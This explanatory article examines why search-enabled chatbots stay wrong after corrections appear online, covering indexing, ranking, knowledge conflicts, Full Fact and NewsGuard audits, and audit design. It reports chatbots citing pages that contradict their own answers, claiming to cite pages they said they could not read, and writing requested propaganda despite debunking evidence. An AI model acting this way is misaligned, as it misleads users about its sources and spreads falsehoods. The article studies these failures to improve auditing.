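# Why chatbots with web search can stay wrong after the correct information is online

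## How a chatbot with web search reaches an answer, and where new information can be lost

Search-connected chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can query the web and use what they find in their answers. Each is built around a large language model, a program that learned patterns from an enormous body of text and uses them to write replies. The training text ends at a date called the training cutoff, and the model has no record of later events unless its developer trains it again. What the model learned in training and can state without searching is called its parametric knowledge, after the numerical parameters that store it. Chatbots use web search largely to find information from after the cutoff.

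A chatbot with web search often gives better answers about an event as time passes, because later reports fill gaps and correct mistakes in the first ones. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial chatbots on multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC News stories, and four of them got more than 90% right. But some errors persist for months after the correct answer is published, and researchers disagree about why. The new page may not be searchable yet, it may be searchable but never appear in the results, or the model may retrieve the page and still answer wrongly.

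Engineers usually divide these systems into two parts. The retriever finds, ranks and returns pages or passages for a query, and the generator is the language model that reads the question and the retrieved text and writes the answer. The text that passes from one to the other is the retrieved context. Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, a survey of such systems, give the standard formula:

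P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, d) · P(d | x), summed over the retrieved documents d

Here x is the question and y a possible answer. The retriever computes P(d | x) and the generator computes P(y | x, d). A correct page can therefore fail to correct the answer because it is missing from the sum, because it has little weight there, or because the generator does not draw the right answer from it. Real chatbots seldom compute this sum. They tend to put all the passages into one context and write one answer, so a misleading passage can also keep the chatbot from using a good one properly.

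### Following one question

For *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after the training cutoffs of the models they tested. In one prompt, they gave the date as 8 August 2026 and asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a lighter OpenAI model, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. The model ran one search, got 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed that Chriss was CEO, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. The publication lag, the time between the first publication of the correct information and the question, was more than five months.

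The model first has to decide whether to search. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Web search*, searching is optional for the model unless the developer requires it. Google describes the same arrangement for Gemini. Anthropic's *Web search tool* says Claude searches for recent events, prices and facts about people or companies that might have changed, but answers directly from what Anthropic calls stable knowledge. A model may not search when a fact seems stable but has changed. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, whether a certain blood lead level in factory workers called for intervention. It applied older, laxer American thresholds and didn't mention that the European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024. The question gave no hint of a recent change, and the researchers warn that models with search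 can also fail on such questions.

A model's coverage of the recent past is also uneven, which makes it harder to decide whether to search. Pęzik and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on events after February 2023, almost two years before its declared cutoff of January 2025. If a model treats everything before the declared date as known, it will skip searches it needs.

When the model does search, it seldom sends the user's own words. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then try narrower queries. The added year helps if it is the right one. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a wrong time qualifier as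 its example of a flawed query, which misdirects the search before retrieval begins.

Some evidence suggests that models are prone to this. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) stated a year in the prompt. When asked for the current year, models gave the stated year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by their verb tense (whether they continued "In 2024 there" with "was" or "will") matched it only 1.7% of the time. These experiments did not involve search, so it is a guess that the same problem affects search queries. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) tested search agents (models that plan and run their own searches) on legal research. The agents leaned towards the period of their training cutoff and wrote between 97 and 227 queries with an explicit time reference. An agent built on the same model, after further training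 that rewarded correct outcomes, wrote more than 500.

A query can also include the old answer. In the PayPal case, Luna searched only paypal.com and included the name Alex Chriss, which fits pages from his time in the job. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of this effect that varied only the agent's starting hypothesis and kept the question and documents the same. When the hypothesis was wrong, some models retrieved less of the evidence against it, some opened less of that evidence, and others opened it but still kept the wrong hypothesis.

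The query then goes to an index, the search engine's stored record of the web. Google explains that there is no central registry of web pages, so its crawlers discover a new page through a link from a page they already know or through a list that the site owner submits. They then fetch the page, and another process analyses and stores it. Google does not guarantee that any of these stages will happen. The delay they add affects freshness, which is how soon and how completely the retriever can find newly published information.

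Some pages never enter the index, for example because the site blocks crawlers with a robots.txt file or requires a login. Google also groups pages with similar content and picks one to represent the group, so it could in principle pick an uncorrected copy of a widely republished story over a corrected one. A site is eligible for ChatGPT's results only if it admits OpenAI's crawler. Developers can also limit the search tool to saved copies of pages, in which case an edit to a page has no effect until a new copy replaces the saved one.

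A chatbot that is blocked from a page may still find the same facts elsewhere. In the BBC test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, which restricts AI crawlers, but still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly. Other outlets had reported most of the same facts.

The retriever then ranks the matching pages, because the index may hold thousands and it returns only a few. Sunil and colleagues describe the two classic scoring methods. BM25 counts how often the query's words occur on a page, gives rare words more weight and adjusts for page length. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn the query and the page into lists of numbers, then measures how closely the lists align. Neither formula includes the page's date. Commercial engines add many other signals (Google cites hundreds of factors), but a long-established page that closely matches the query can still outrank a recent correction.

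Dense retrieval can also fail because the retriever's neural network is itself a language model with parametric knowledge. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) describes how such a retriever can favour passages that contain the answer it has memorised over passages that are relevant to the question. If the fact has changed since training, the memorised answer is likely to be the old one.

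A search typically returns a list of titles and short extracts, or snippets. With OpenAI's tool, a reasoning model can open a page or search within it, but it doesn't have to. Settings cap how much result text reaches the model. Anthropic's newer tool has Claude write code that filters the results before it reads them. Claude then reads much less irrelevant text, but a filter based on a wrong assumption can remove the one page that has the correct information.

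To test how deeply models read search results, Walters and colleagues gave seven model configurations the same ten results for each fact, always including the correct page. Depending on the model, 2.6% to 76.0% of runs ended with no page opened. Answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Part of that gap may come from differences between the models, because qwen3-8b, which most often opened no pages, was also the least accurate overall.

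A retrieved page can still fail to affect the answer at the last step, when the model reads it. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when the retrieved context and the model's parametric knowledge support different answers, and parametric override when the model then answers from its parametric knowledge. Retrieved pages can also contradict each other. Many are outdated evidence, meaning genuine pages that were correct when written but no longer are, and they stay online beside the newer ones. Hu and colleagues call it distraction when the model would answer correctly from the right evidence alone but goes wrong when other documents surround it, and an interpretation error when it fails even on the right evidence alone.

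The model can also make errors when it writes its answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists numerical slips, incomplete answers and failures to abstain among its types of generation error. A model can also cite a page that contradicts its answer. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, when models gave outdated answers to open questions that asked for a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to those answers led to pages that contradicted them. Those pages had come through every earlier step.

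### Freshness, the rest of retrieval, and generation

A chatbot's search can miss a correct page because the page isn't in the index, or because the retriever ranks it too low, such as fortieth. People often describe either problem as the search being "out of date". Waiting fixes a delay in indexing, but it doesn't help if robots.txt blocks the page or a poor query fails to find it. Retrieval therefore depends on whether the page is accessible, ranked high enough and chosen, as well as on how fresh the index is. Generation depends on whether the model treats the text as true and interprets it correctly.

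Retrieval and generation are harder to separate, since the same model often writes the queries, picks the sources and composes the answer. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that this affects their own classification of errors, because wording queries and selecting sources depend on the model's abilities even when the resulting error looks like a search failure.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares agents on 366 questions for which some retrieved the needed evidence and others did not. Agents that retrieved it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not. The evidence was therefore nearly indispensable, but the comparison doesn't show whether the successful agents were better at searching or already knew enough to guess what to search for.

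A workable convention is to classify wrong answers by whether the retrieved context contained sufficient evidence, meaning enough to answer the question correctly. An error counts under generation if the evidence was sufficient and under retrieval if it was not, even if the cause was the model's own query or its failure to open a page. The model may therefore cause many of the errors counted under retrieval, and a better search engine would not necessarily prevent them.

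### Adding up the errors

Joren (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, introduced the split between sufficient and insufficient context in order to tell whether errors arise because the model fails to use what it has or because it has too little. With the decision to search added, every wrong answer falls into exactly one of three terms:

P(wrong) = P(no search) · P(wrong | no search)
+ P(search, evidence insufficient) · P(wrong | search, evidence insufficient)
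+ P(search, evidence sufficient) · P(wrong | search, evidence sufficient)

None of the conditional probabilities has to be 0 or 1. A model can be right without searching, and it can be right with little evidence, either from memory or by a lucky guess. It can also decline to answer. However, Joren found that the larger models of 2024 often gave a wrong answer on insufficient context when they should have abstained. These wrong answers increase the second term.

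In an invented example, a chatbot is asked 1,000 questions. It answers 100 without searching and gets half of those wrong. It searches for the other 900 but lacks sufficient evidence for 12% of them, and it gets 60% of that group wrong. It gets 4% of the remaining searched questions wrong.

| Group (invented figures) | Questions | Share wrong | Errors | Errors if retrieval were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
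| No search | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Search, evidence insufficient | 108 | 60% | about 65 | 0 |
| Search, evidence sufficient | 792 | 4% | about 32 | 36 |
| All | 1,000 | | about 147 | 86 |

Insufficient evidence causes the most errors here, but perfect retrieval would still leave 86 of the 147. In 50 of those, the chatbot never searched. The other 36 would be misreadings, because the model would have sufficient evidence for 900 questions (the 792 that already had it and the 108 that lacked it) and would misread it for 4% of them. Perfect reading alone would leave about 115 errors, and always searching alone would leave about 107.

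The figure of 86 is probably too optimistic because it assumes that the rescued questions are no harder to interpret than the others. A question whose answer is hard to find may well be hard to interpret too. Hu and colleagues allow for this by testing each failure for both faults separately. The largest term in their results differs from the largest in the BBC study, so the results clearly depend on the choice of questions and the method of counting.

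### What each explanation predicts as time passes

Suppose that freshness changes and nothing else does. Let F(t) be the share of the needed pages that have entered the index at publication lag t. In the invented example 88% of searches deliver sufficient evidence once every page is in, so at lag t the share is 0.88 · F(t), and the expected number of errors is

errors(t) = 50 + 900 · [0.60 · (1 − 0.88 · F(t)) + 0.04 · 0.88 · F(t)] ≈ 590 − 444 · F(t)

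The chatbot makes 590 errors when none of the pages are indexed, about 368 when half are, and about 147 when all are. Once all the pages are indexed, waiting longer does not reduce the errors further.

If indexing delay were the only cause of errors, the curve would fall to zero, because the chatbot would always search, find what was in the index and read it correctly. If delay played no part, the curve would be flat from the start. It would be low if the pages were indexed before the first measurement and few other faults remained, and high if the pages were permanently blocked or the model did not search. A mixture of delay and lasting faults would make the curve fall and then level off above zero.

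Even weeks after the news comes out, that levelling off can come from poor ranking or skipped searches as well as from the generator. Suppose three more invented chatbots each answer 1,000 questions, with every needed page in the index. The first always searches and never misreads, but poor ranking leaves it without sufficient evidence on 245 questions, and it gets 60% of those wrong. The second handles every search perfectly but answers 294 questions from memory and gets half of them wrong. The third always searches and always has sufficient evidence, but misreads it on 147 questions. All three level off at 147 errors, but only the third has a generator that fails to use the evidence it was given.

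An error rate that falls over time may also have causes other than indexing. Follow-up stories appear over the same period, and a fact that twenty outlets repeat is easier to find than a fact in one report, even if the first report was indexed within minutes. Over longer periods, the developer may change the search system or retrain the model on text that covers the event, either of which would lower the error rate without improving freshness. The error rate can also rise if the facts change again while the older pages stay online.

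An investigator can't distinguish these cases from the error rate alone. Doing so also requires either a record of whether the model searched and what it received, or an experiment that replaces one part of the system and leaves the others unchanged. Even finding out how the error rate changes over time requires measurements at several delays after publication. Suzgun and colleagues asked their questions within about a day of publication, so their results don't show how quickly the error rate changes after that.

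## Asking the same question before and after a correction is published

The most direct way to find out whether a correction reaches a chatbot is to ask it the same question before and after the correction is published. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has done this since February 2026 and published its first results in August. While writing each fact check, its reporters drafted a neutral question that a reader might reasonably ask about the claim. They put the question to ChatGPT, three Gemini models and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, just before publication and again once the fact check was online.

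Full Fact found 39 major errors in the first five months. It lists 33 from before a correction was published and 6 from after, and 27 of the 33 concern pictures or videos. Some entries cover several models, so the table below counts each model's wrong answers separately.

| Model | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 23 | 3 |
| ChatGPT | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
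| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |
| All | 60 | 7 |

Six of the seven later errors repeat earlier ones, so the headline figure of 39 counts some errors twice.

The drop from 60 to 7 doesn't show what share of the errors persisted, because Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked or how many it asked again. Its article gives later results for only 16 of the 60 wrong answers, of which the models corrected 10 and repeated 6. If Full Fact asked the questions behind all 60 again and the models got the other 44 right, 10% of the errors persisted. If it never asked those 44 again, the figure is 38%.

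### Three contrasting cases

On 10 July a cabin window broke on a Ryanair flight from Greece to Germany, and a passenger went partly through it. A fake picture of the damage spread online, and Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said it was real. After the fact check came out, all three answered correctly. Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane* reports that the picture had an invisible watermark from OpenAI's tools, so ChatGPT's first answer was wrong about a picture made with its own developer's technology.

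The models did less well on a supposed photo of Earth from NASA's Artemis II mission. According to Full Fact's *Fake image of Earth from Artemis II mission shared online*, the image had a watermark from Google's AI tools and showed a five-sided window, while the real capsule's windows have four sides. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro called it real before and after the fact check was published. Grok and one Gemini model used the fact check to correct themselves. It isn't clear which Gemini model did so, because the only two listed as initially wrong about this picture stayed wrong. It may have been 3.1 Pro, which had accepted a second fake Artemis picture.

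In the Artemis case, one of Google's three Gemini models found the fact check. If the reporters questioned all three at about the same time, the page was probably already available to Google's search, so slow indexing is unlikely to explain the other two models' errors.

In the third case, Grok replaced one error with another. Fake news clips claimed that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, said the UK had "lost its moral compass" and that Keir Starmer had banned him from the country. Grok correctly denied the ban but treated the quotation as real. After the fact check was published, Grok corrected that error but wrongly added that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. Full Fact's article on the clips calls him the mayor in its opening line. Mamdani took office in January 2026, so Grok may have relied on older knowledge from its training, but an outdated web page could have caused the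 same mistake.

Full Fact published no search records that would show whether a model that repeated an error had failed to search, failed to find the fact check, or found it and ignored it. All three are plausible. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) describes a model that could choose whether to search and reported the boxer Ricky Hatton as alive after he had died. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* points more towards a failure to find good pages. In the Full Fact trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash cited fake news articles when it falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs.

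### The companies' replies

Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through the API, a developer channel that most people don't use. Google retested the claims on the Gemini website after Full Fact contacted it, and said that Gemini consistently debunked them. OpenAI also pointed out that the API differs from the ordinary ChatGPT. It added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files, and considered this important for interpreting the results. X did not respond to questions about Grok.

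The complaint about old models is only partly right, because Full Fact included Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it described as part of Google's most recent generation. That model made 7 of the 28 Gemini errors before publication and 2 of the 4 after. It may still be more accurate than the two older models, but a fair comparison would require the number of questions each model answered.

Google's retest came after the fact checks, in many cases months after, so it doesn't show how the consumer Gemini website would have answered beforehand. It suggests that the website handles these claims well once corrections are online. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) also reports good results, for false narratives that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026.

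Developer and consumer versions of chatbots behave differently, and the consumer version isn't always more likely to fetch the current page. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) set up their own websites and logged every request chatbots made to them. Gemini's API fetched a page again for each question, but the Gemini app answered from a stored copy when the same user asked again. Grok's API always reused its stored copy, while its app did so only sometimes.

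OpenAI's point about links is stronger. Chen and colleagues found that the search tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could not read text that a page loads only through JavaScript, the code that browsers run to build many pages. A model given a link to a social media post may therefore get little of the post, and perhaps not the picture. Some answers in the trial look like guesses. When the reporters asked about an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as the back of a bus and ChatGPT identified it as a car boot sale.

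A model that can't see a picture should say so, so these answers are still errors. But they don't show that the model looked at a fake and failed to recognise it. The objection also doesn't apply to the six entries about other kinds of claims, or explain why some models gave correct answers after a fact check and others didn't, since they presumably received the same link both times.

Full Fact's error counts are a poor guide to how often chatbots are wrong in general, because fact-checkers choose claims likely to mislead people. Grok has the most errors on Full Fact's list, yet Stanford HAI reports that in February 2026 Grok 4 got 95.0% of the same-day BBC questions right, which were multiple-choice questions about published text.

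### Regression to the mean

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, partly because the model generates text with some randomness and partly because search results vary. If a researcher repeats only the questions that a chatbot got wrong, the second set of answers will tend to be better even if nothing has changed, because some of the wrong answers were bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

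If a chatbot has a 50% chance of getting each of 80 questions wrong, it will make about 40 errors. If an investigator then repeats only the questions it got wrong, it will make about 20 errors, so the error count will appear to have halved even though no new information has appeared online. If the investigator instead repeats all 80, the chatbot will also get wrong about 20 of the 40 questions it first got right, and the total will stay at about 40.

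The size of the effect depends on how consistent the chatbot is. Let p be the chance of a wrong answer to a given question, which may differ from one question to the next. Among questions that the chatbot got wrong the first time, the expected share it gets wrong the second time is

E[p²] / E[p]

where E is the average over all the questions. If p is 0.5 for every question, this gives 0.25 / 0.5, or 50%. If p is 0.9 for half the questions and 0.1 for the rest, the average is still 0.5, but the chatbot now repeats 82% of its errors. If it always gets the same questions wrong, it repeats all of them. A single answer to each question can't show which of these situations applies.

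Chance alone could produce the Full Fact totals. If the models gave 600 answers, each with a 10% chance of error, they would make about 60 errors. If they were asked those 60 questions again, they would make about 6 errors, which is the number of repeated errors that Full Fact lists. This assumes that all the questions were equally hard, which is very unlikely, and that the reporters repeated all 60. But without repeated sampling, we can't tell how much of the improvement was luck.

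Some of the corrected answers clearly drew on newly published pages. When Grok corrected itself about a fake image of a Jewish charity's ambulances burning, it referred to Full Fact's fact check, which was not online when Grok was first asked. A Gemini model did the same on a false story about the commentator Katie Hopkins. However, both models might have answered correctly on a second try even without the new pages.

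Chen and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for outdated answers about real websites, so they used a control. They asked each service to quote changing text from 90 busy homepages. One version of the question used the page's normal address, for which the service might have an old copy. The other added a random tag to the address, which forced a new fetch.

For OpenAI, 10 pages produced a wrong answer only at the normal address, and 9 did so only at the tagged address. An old copy could not have caused the 9, so most or all of the 10 may also have been ordinary mistakes rather than effects of old copies. For Anthropic, the counts were 20 at the normal address and 3 at the tagged address, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance.

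### Other studies that repeat their questions

Very few published studies test search-connected chatbots with the same questions before and after new information appears, and none of those described here measures accuracy on real news at several intervals after publication. Two experiments from 2026 come close, because the researchers created the new information themselves and knew exactly when it went online.

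Chen and colleagues asked about a page on their own site, changed the page and asked again after a delay. OpenAI's API began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes. Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated answers for a day or more. The researchers also asked for the current value of public counters, such as the number of the latest Ethereum block, every 45 minutes for about three days. Google's answers were almost always current. OpenAI's typically lagged by about an hour, xAI's by about eight hours and Anthropic's by about eleven.

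Even when website logs showed that OpenAI's system had fetched the updated page, about 60% of its follow-up answers still gave the old version. These outdated answers used about a third fewer input tokens (the units of text that a model reads), which suggests that the model never received the new page, rather than reading and ignoring it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tool may answer from a stored copy and use the fetch only to refresh that copy for the next question. If so, the errors occur in retrieval rather than generation.

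These delays apply to pages whose address the model already has. They don't account for the time a new page takes to enter a search index or the chance that a search misses it. Fact checks are usually new pages, so their delays may be quite different.

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured this earlier stage. They published 27 articles on popular websites about an invented concept, an invented product and a matter of opinion. Then they gave ten AI search services the same prompts every day for 15 days. Eight of the ten cited the articles on the invented concept within a week. Among services that cited any of the researchers' articles, the first citation took between 24 hours and more than five days.

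A service that had cited the articles once did not always do so again. From the first citation onwards, 62.9% of answers about the invented concept cited one of the articles. The share was 93.7% for Grok and 35.0% for ChatGPT. Someone who asked ChatGPT once might conclude that it hadn't found the articles, even if it had cited them the day before.

After day 11 the researchers deleted everything. Citations fell, but Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, still cited the deleted articles about the invented concept on days 12 to 15. This suggests that chatbots can keep citing a false story for several days after an outlet withdraws it. However, the study measured citations and distinctive phrases, so it doesn't show how quickly a chatbot corrects a wrong answer.

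Older studies cover longer periods but have less control over what changed. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost daily from July to November 2024. It examined how the models' behaviour changed over that time, including across model updates, and what election outcome they implicitly predicted. It did not test whether particular corrections appeared in the models' answers.

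*LLMs as information warriors?* (2024) tested chatbots from Google, Microsoft and Perplexity in 2023 and again in 2024 on Russian disinformation about the war in Ukraine. All three became more accurate in English. In Ukrainian, Perplexity's accuracy rose from 64% to 89%, but the other two got worse, partly because they declined more prompts. Because the rounds were a year apart, changes to the products could explain either trend as well as new information could.

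### How to design an audit by publication lag

A fact-checking organisation is well placed to run a better test because it knows in advance when a correction will appear. Full Fact announced in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* that it is already building a public benchmark of leading models. To find out why errors persist, an audit would have to settle its questions and their wording before the first round, then repeat all of them, including those the chatbot first got right. Repeating every question removes the selection that causes regression to the mean and also catches new errors, like Grok's about Mamdani.

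The auditor would ask each question shortly before publication and then at several intervals afterward, perhaps an hour, a day, three days, a week and a month. Chen and colleagues found delays from half an hour to more than a day, and Liu and colleagues found delays of more than five days, so a single follow-up could easily come too early. Early questions can also affect later answers, because the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI share stored pages between customers, and the auditor's own question could cause an old copy to be stored. The auditor could avoid this by assigning questions to intervals at random, so that the chatbot gets some of them for the first time after a week.

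At each lag, the auditor would ask the chatbot every question several times, each in a fresh session. If a chatbot is wrong half the time, there is a 50% chance that a single answer will make it look reliably wrong, but only about a one in a thousand chance that ten independent answers will all be wrong. It would also help to record refusals separately from errors, keep the model version fixed, and compare both the API with the consumer app and links with uploaded images. Those comparisons would answer most of the companies' objections.

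The auditor also needs a record of each search's queries and results, the pages opened, and the text the model received. With that record, the auditor can assign every error to one of the three groups from the previous section: no search, insufficient evidence, or sufficient evidence that the model failed to use. Citations are not an adequate substitute. In the homepage test, xAI's model cited the page in nearly every answer but said in 46% of them that it could not read the page. A publisher's server logs help somewhat, but they show no request when a model answers from a stored copy, and xAI's requests look like those of ordinary browsers.

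Finally, the audit needs control questions about similar claims for which no new information is published during the test. If the error rate falls from 40% to 15% on the corrected claims and from 40% to 32% on the controls, the new information accounts for about 17 percentage points of the improvement. The other 8 points would have happened anyway, for example because the developer updated the search system.

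Good controls are hard to find, because another outlet may debunk a control claim at any time. A fact-checker could create them by delaying a random selection of its articles for a few days, but false claims would then go uncorrected for longer. Invented topics, like those of Liu and colleagues, avoid that problem, but they have almost no competing coverage, so a chatbot may adopt a correction about them more easily than one about a widely repeated false story.

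## Repeated audits that use new questions each time

Most recurring audits of chatbots use new questions in every round, because old hoaxes stop being news and companies can fix an answer once they know someone is testing it. After NPR showed Microsoft some queries that had produced bad AI summaries in Bing, the search engine stopped generating summaries for them.

Audits of this kind compare one generation of chatbots with the next. People often cite them as evidence that chatbots don't correct themselves as coverage of an event builds up, but they don't measure that. An error rate depends on at least the version of the chatbot (v), the publication lag (t) and the questions (q), so it can be written e(v, t, q). A before-and-after trial like Full Fact's tries to measure

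e(v, t₂, q) − e(v, t₁, q)

where only the lag changes. A recurring audit with new questions measures

e(v₂, t, q₂) − e(v₁, t, q₁)

where the lag stays roughly the same and both the chatbot and the questions change.

Suppose a chatbot gets 30% of questions wrong in the week a false story spreads and 5% wrong a month later, and next year's version does the same. Audits done only in the first week would find 30% both times. A reader might conclude that the errors never go away, although most disappear within a month.

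### NewsGuard's audits of false claims

The best-known series comes from NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites. It began auditing chatbots in 2024, at first monthly and now quarterly. For each audit, its analysts choose ten false claims spreading at the time and write three prompts about each. The innocent prompt is a neutral question, the leading prompt is worded as if the claim were true, and the malign prompt is written as if by someone who wants to produce propaganda. Each chatbot therefore gives 30 answers per audit.

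According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search. Chatbots that used to cite their training cutoff or avoid a sensitive subject now search for an answer, and sometimes they find it on a propaganda site.

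A chatbot that declines to answer can't repeat a false claim, so the rise in false answers from 18% of prompts in 2024 to 35% in 2025 exaggerates how much worse the answers became. The chatbots attempted 69% of the prompts in 2024 and all of them in 2025. Among attempted answers, the false share rose from 26% (18/69) to 35%, an increase of 9 percentage points instead of 17.

Correct answers also became more common. A press release from NewsGuard (2025) gives a broader fail rate that includes refusals, which fell from 49% to 35%. The chatbots therefore debunked the claim in 51% of answers in 2024 and 65% in 2025. Assuming a correct answer does no harm, users were worse off overall in 2025 only if a false answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a refusal.

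The monthly results also vary widely. The table adds results for June 2025 from *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025) and for July from *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (NewsGuard, 2025).

| Audit | Repeated the claim | No response | Debunked the claim | False share of attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
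| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The share of attempted answers that were false rose by 14 points between July and August 2025, more than it rose over the whole year. New models may explain part of the jump, but the claims were also new. The subject matter can also change completely. In May 2025, the audit covered claims from the Pravda network, a group of Russian sites designed to influence AI models. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports a fail rate of 24% for that audit.

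The three hundred answers in each audit concern only ten claims, and chatbots that search much the same web will tend to get the same claims wrong. Suppose that error rates differ between claims with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess. An average over ten claims then has a standard error of 20/√10, or about 6.3 points, and the difference between two audits has a standard error of about 8.9. The 9-point rise is about one standard error, so the choice of claims could easily have produced it. NewsGuard could check this by also testing the previous year's models on each year's claims, where developers still offer those models.

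The average also combines very different rates for individual chatbots. Euronews (2025) reports that in August 2025 the rates ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi. Mistral's Le Chat was at 37% in both years. Each figure is based on 30 answers, and Pi counts as much towards the average as ChatGPT.

NewsGuard's prompts are deliberately difficult. In response to a malign prompt, a chatbot may write the propaganda the user asked for even if it has retrieved a page that debunks the claim, and better search would not prevent that. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends these prompts on the grounds that real users include people who have an agenda or spread propaganda. That is a good reason to test them, but because the prompts are so difficult, 35% isn't an estimate of how often an ordinary news question gets a false answer.

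NewsGuard says on the same page that it tests claims in the month they spread. It warns that anyone who repeats an audit weeks or months later will probably get different results, partly because chatbots begin to cite new debunks. So its audits measure chatbots' answers before they have changed much in response to new coverage.

One claim from the June 2025 audit shows how hard that period can be. During the war between Israel and Iran, social media users posted flight-tracking screenshots as evidence that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. The flights belonged to Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline, and none of them entered Iranian airspace. Six days after the claim appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. Cargolux had published a denial on its website, but *The Telegraph* and News.com.au, which NewsGuard rates as reliable, had promoted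 the story. A retriever that favoured established newspapers could have made the error more likely.

In January 2026 the rate was more than 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That is lower than in August 2025 but higher than in July 2025. The January audit included the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which the August one did not. NewsGuard repeated the audit in May 2026, but its public announcement gives no error rate, and the report is available only on request. In a separate 2026 audit, NewsGuard found false claims in 33% of answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. When asked in Mandarin about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president, DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

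### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

A chatbot's error rate is easier to interpret when compared with that of the alternative, which for most people is a search engine. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran, but left out malign prompts. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines: Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex.

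The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, for example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots pointed out that the question's premise was false.

To count as a debunk, an answer had to correct the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. NPR called an answer muddled if it did only some of these things. Meta AI, for instance, said that a claim about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France came from the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never reported it, and a fake video had used its name. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

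For the comparison with search, NPR counted only complete failures to challenge the false story. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. This is a strong result because the rule favors search engines, which pass with one good link even if the user never clicks on it.

The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the results themselves. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Bing's failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. In some cases, the first page of results probably had a good link while the summary repeated the falsehood. The error would then have come from how the system chose pages or wrote the summary. The averages can't confirm this, because Bing showed summaries for fewer than half the queries and NPR did not assess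 Yandex's summaries.

Other evidence suggests that the available pages contribute to the errors. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a narrative than when it succeeded. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Google objected that the queries were rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links.

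The results do not establish an improvement on NewsGuard's 65% in August 2025, because the later test had no malign prompts and fewer chatbots. Its narratives had also first appeared up to seven months earlier, so fact-checkers had had longer to respond to some of them. Sorting the answers by the age of the narrative would roughly show how much the extra time matters, though older narratives might also be easier for other reasons.

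### Ordinary news questions

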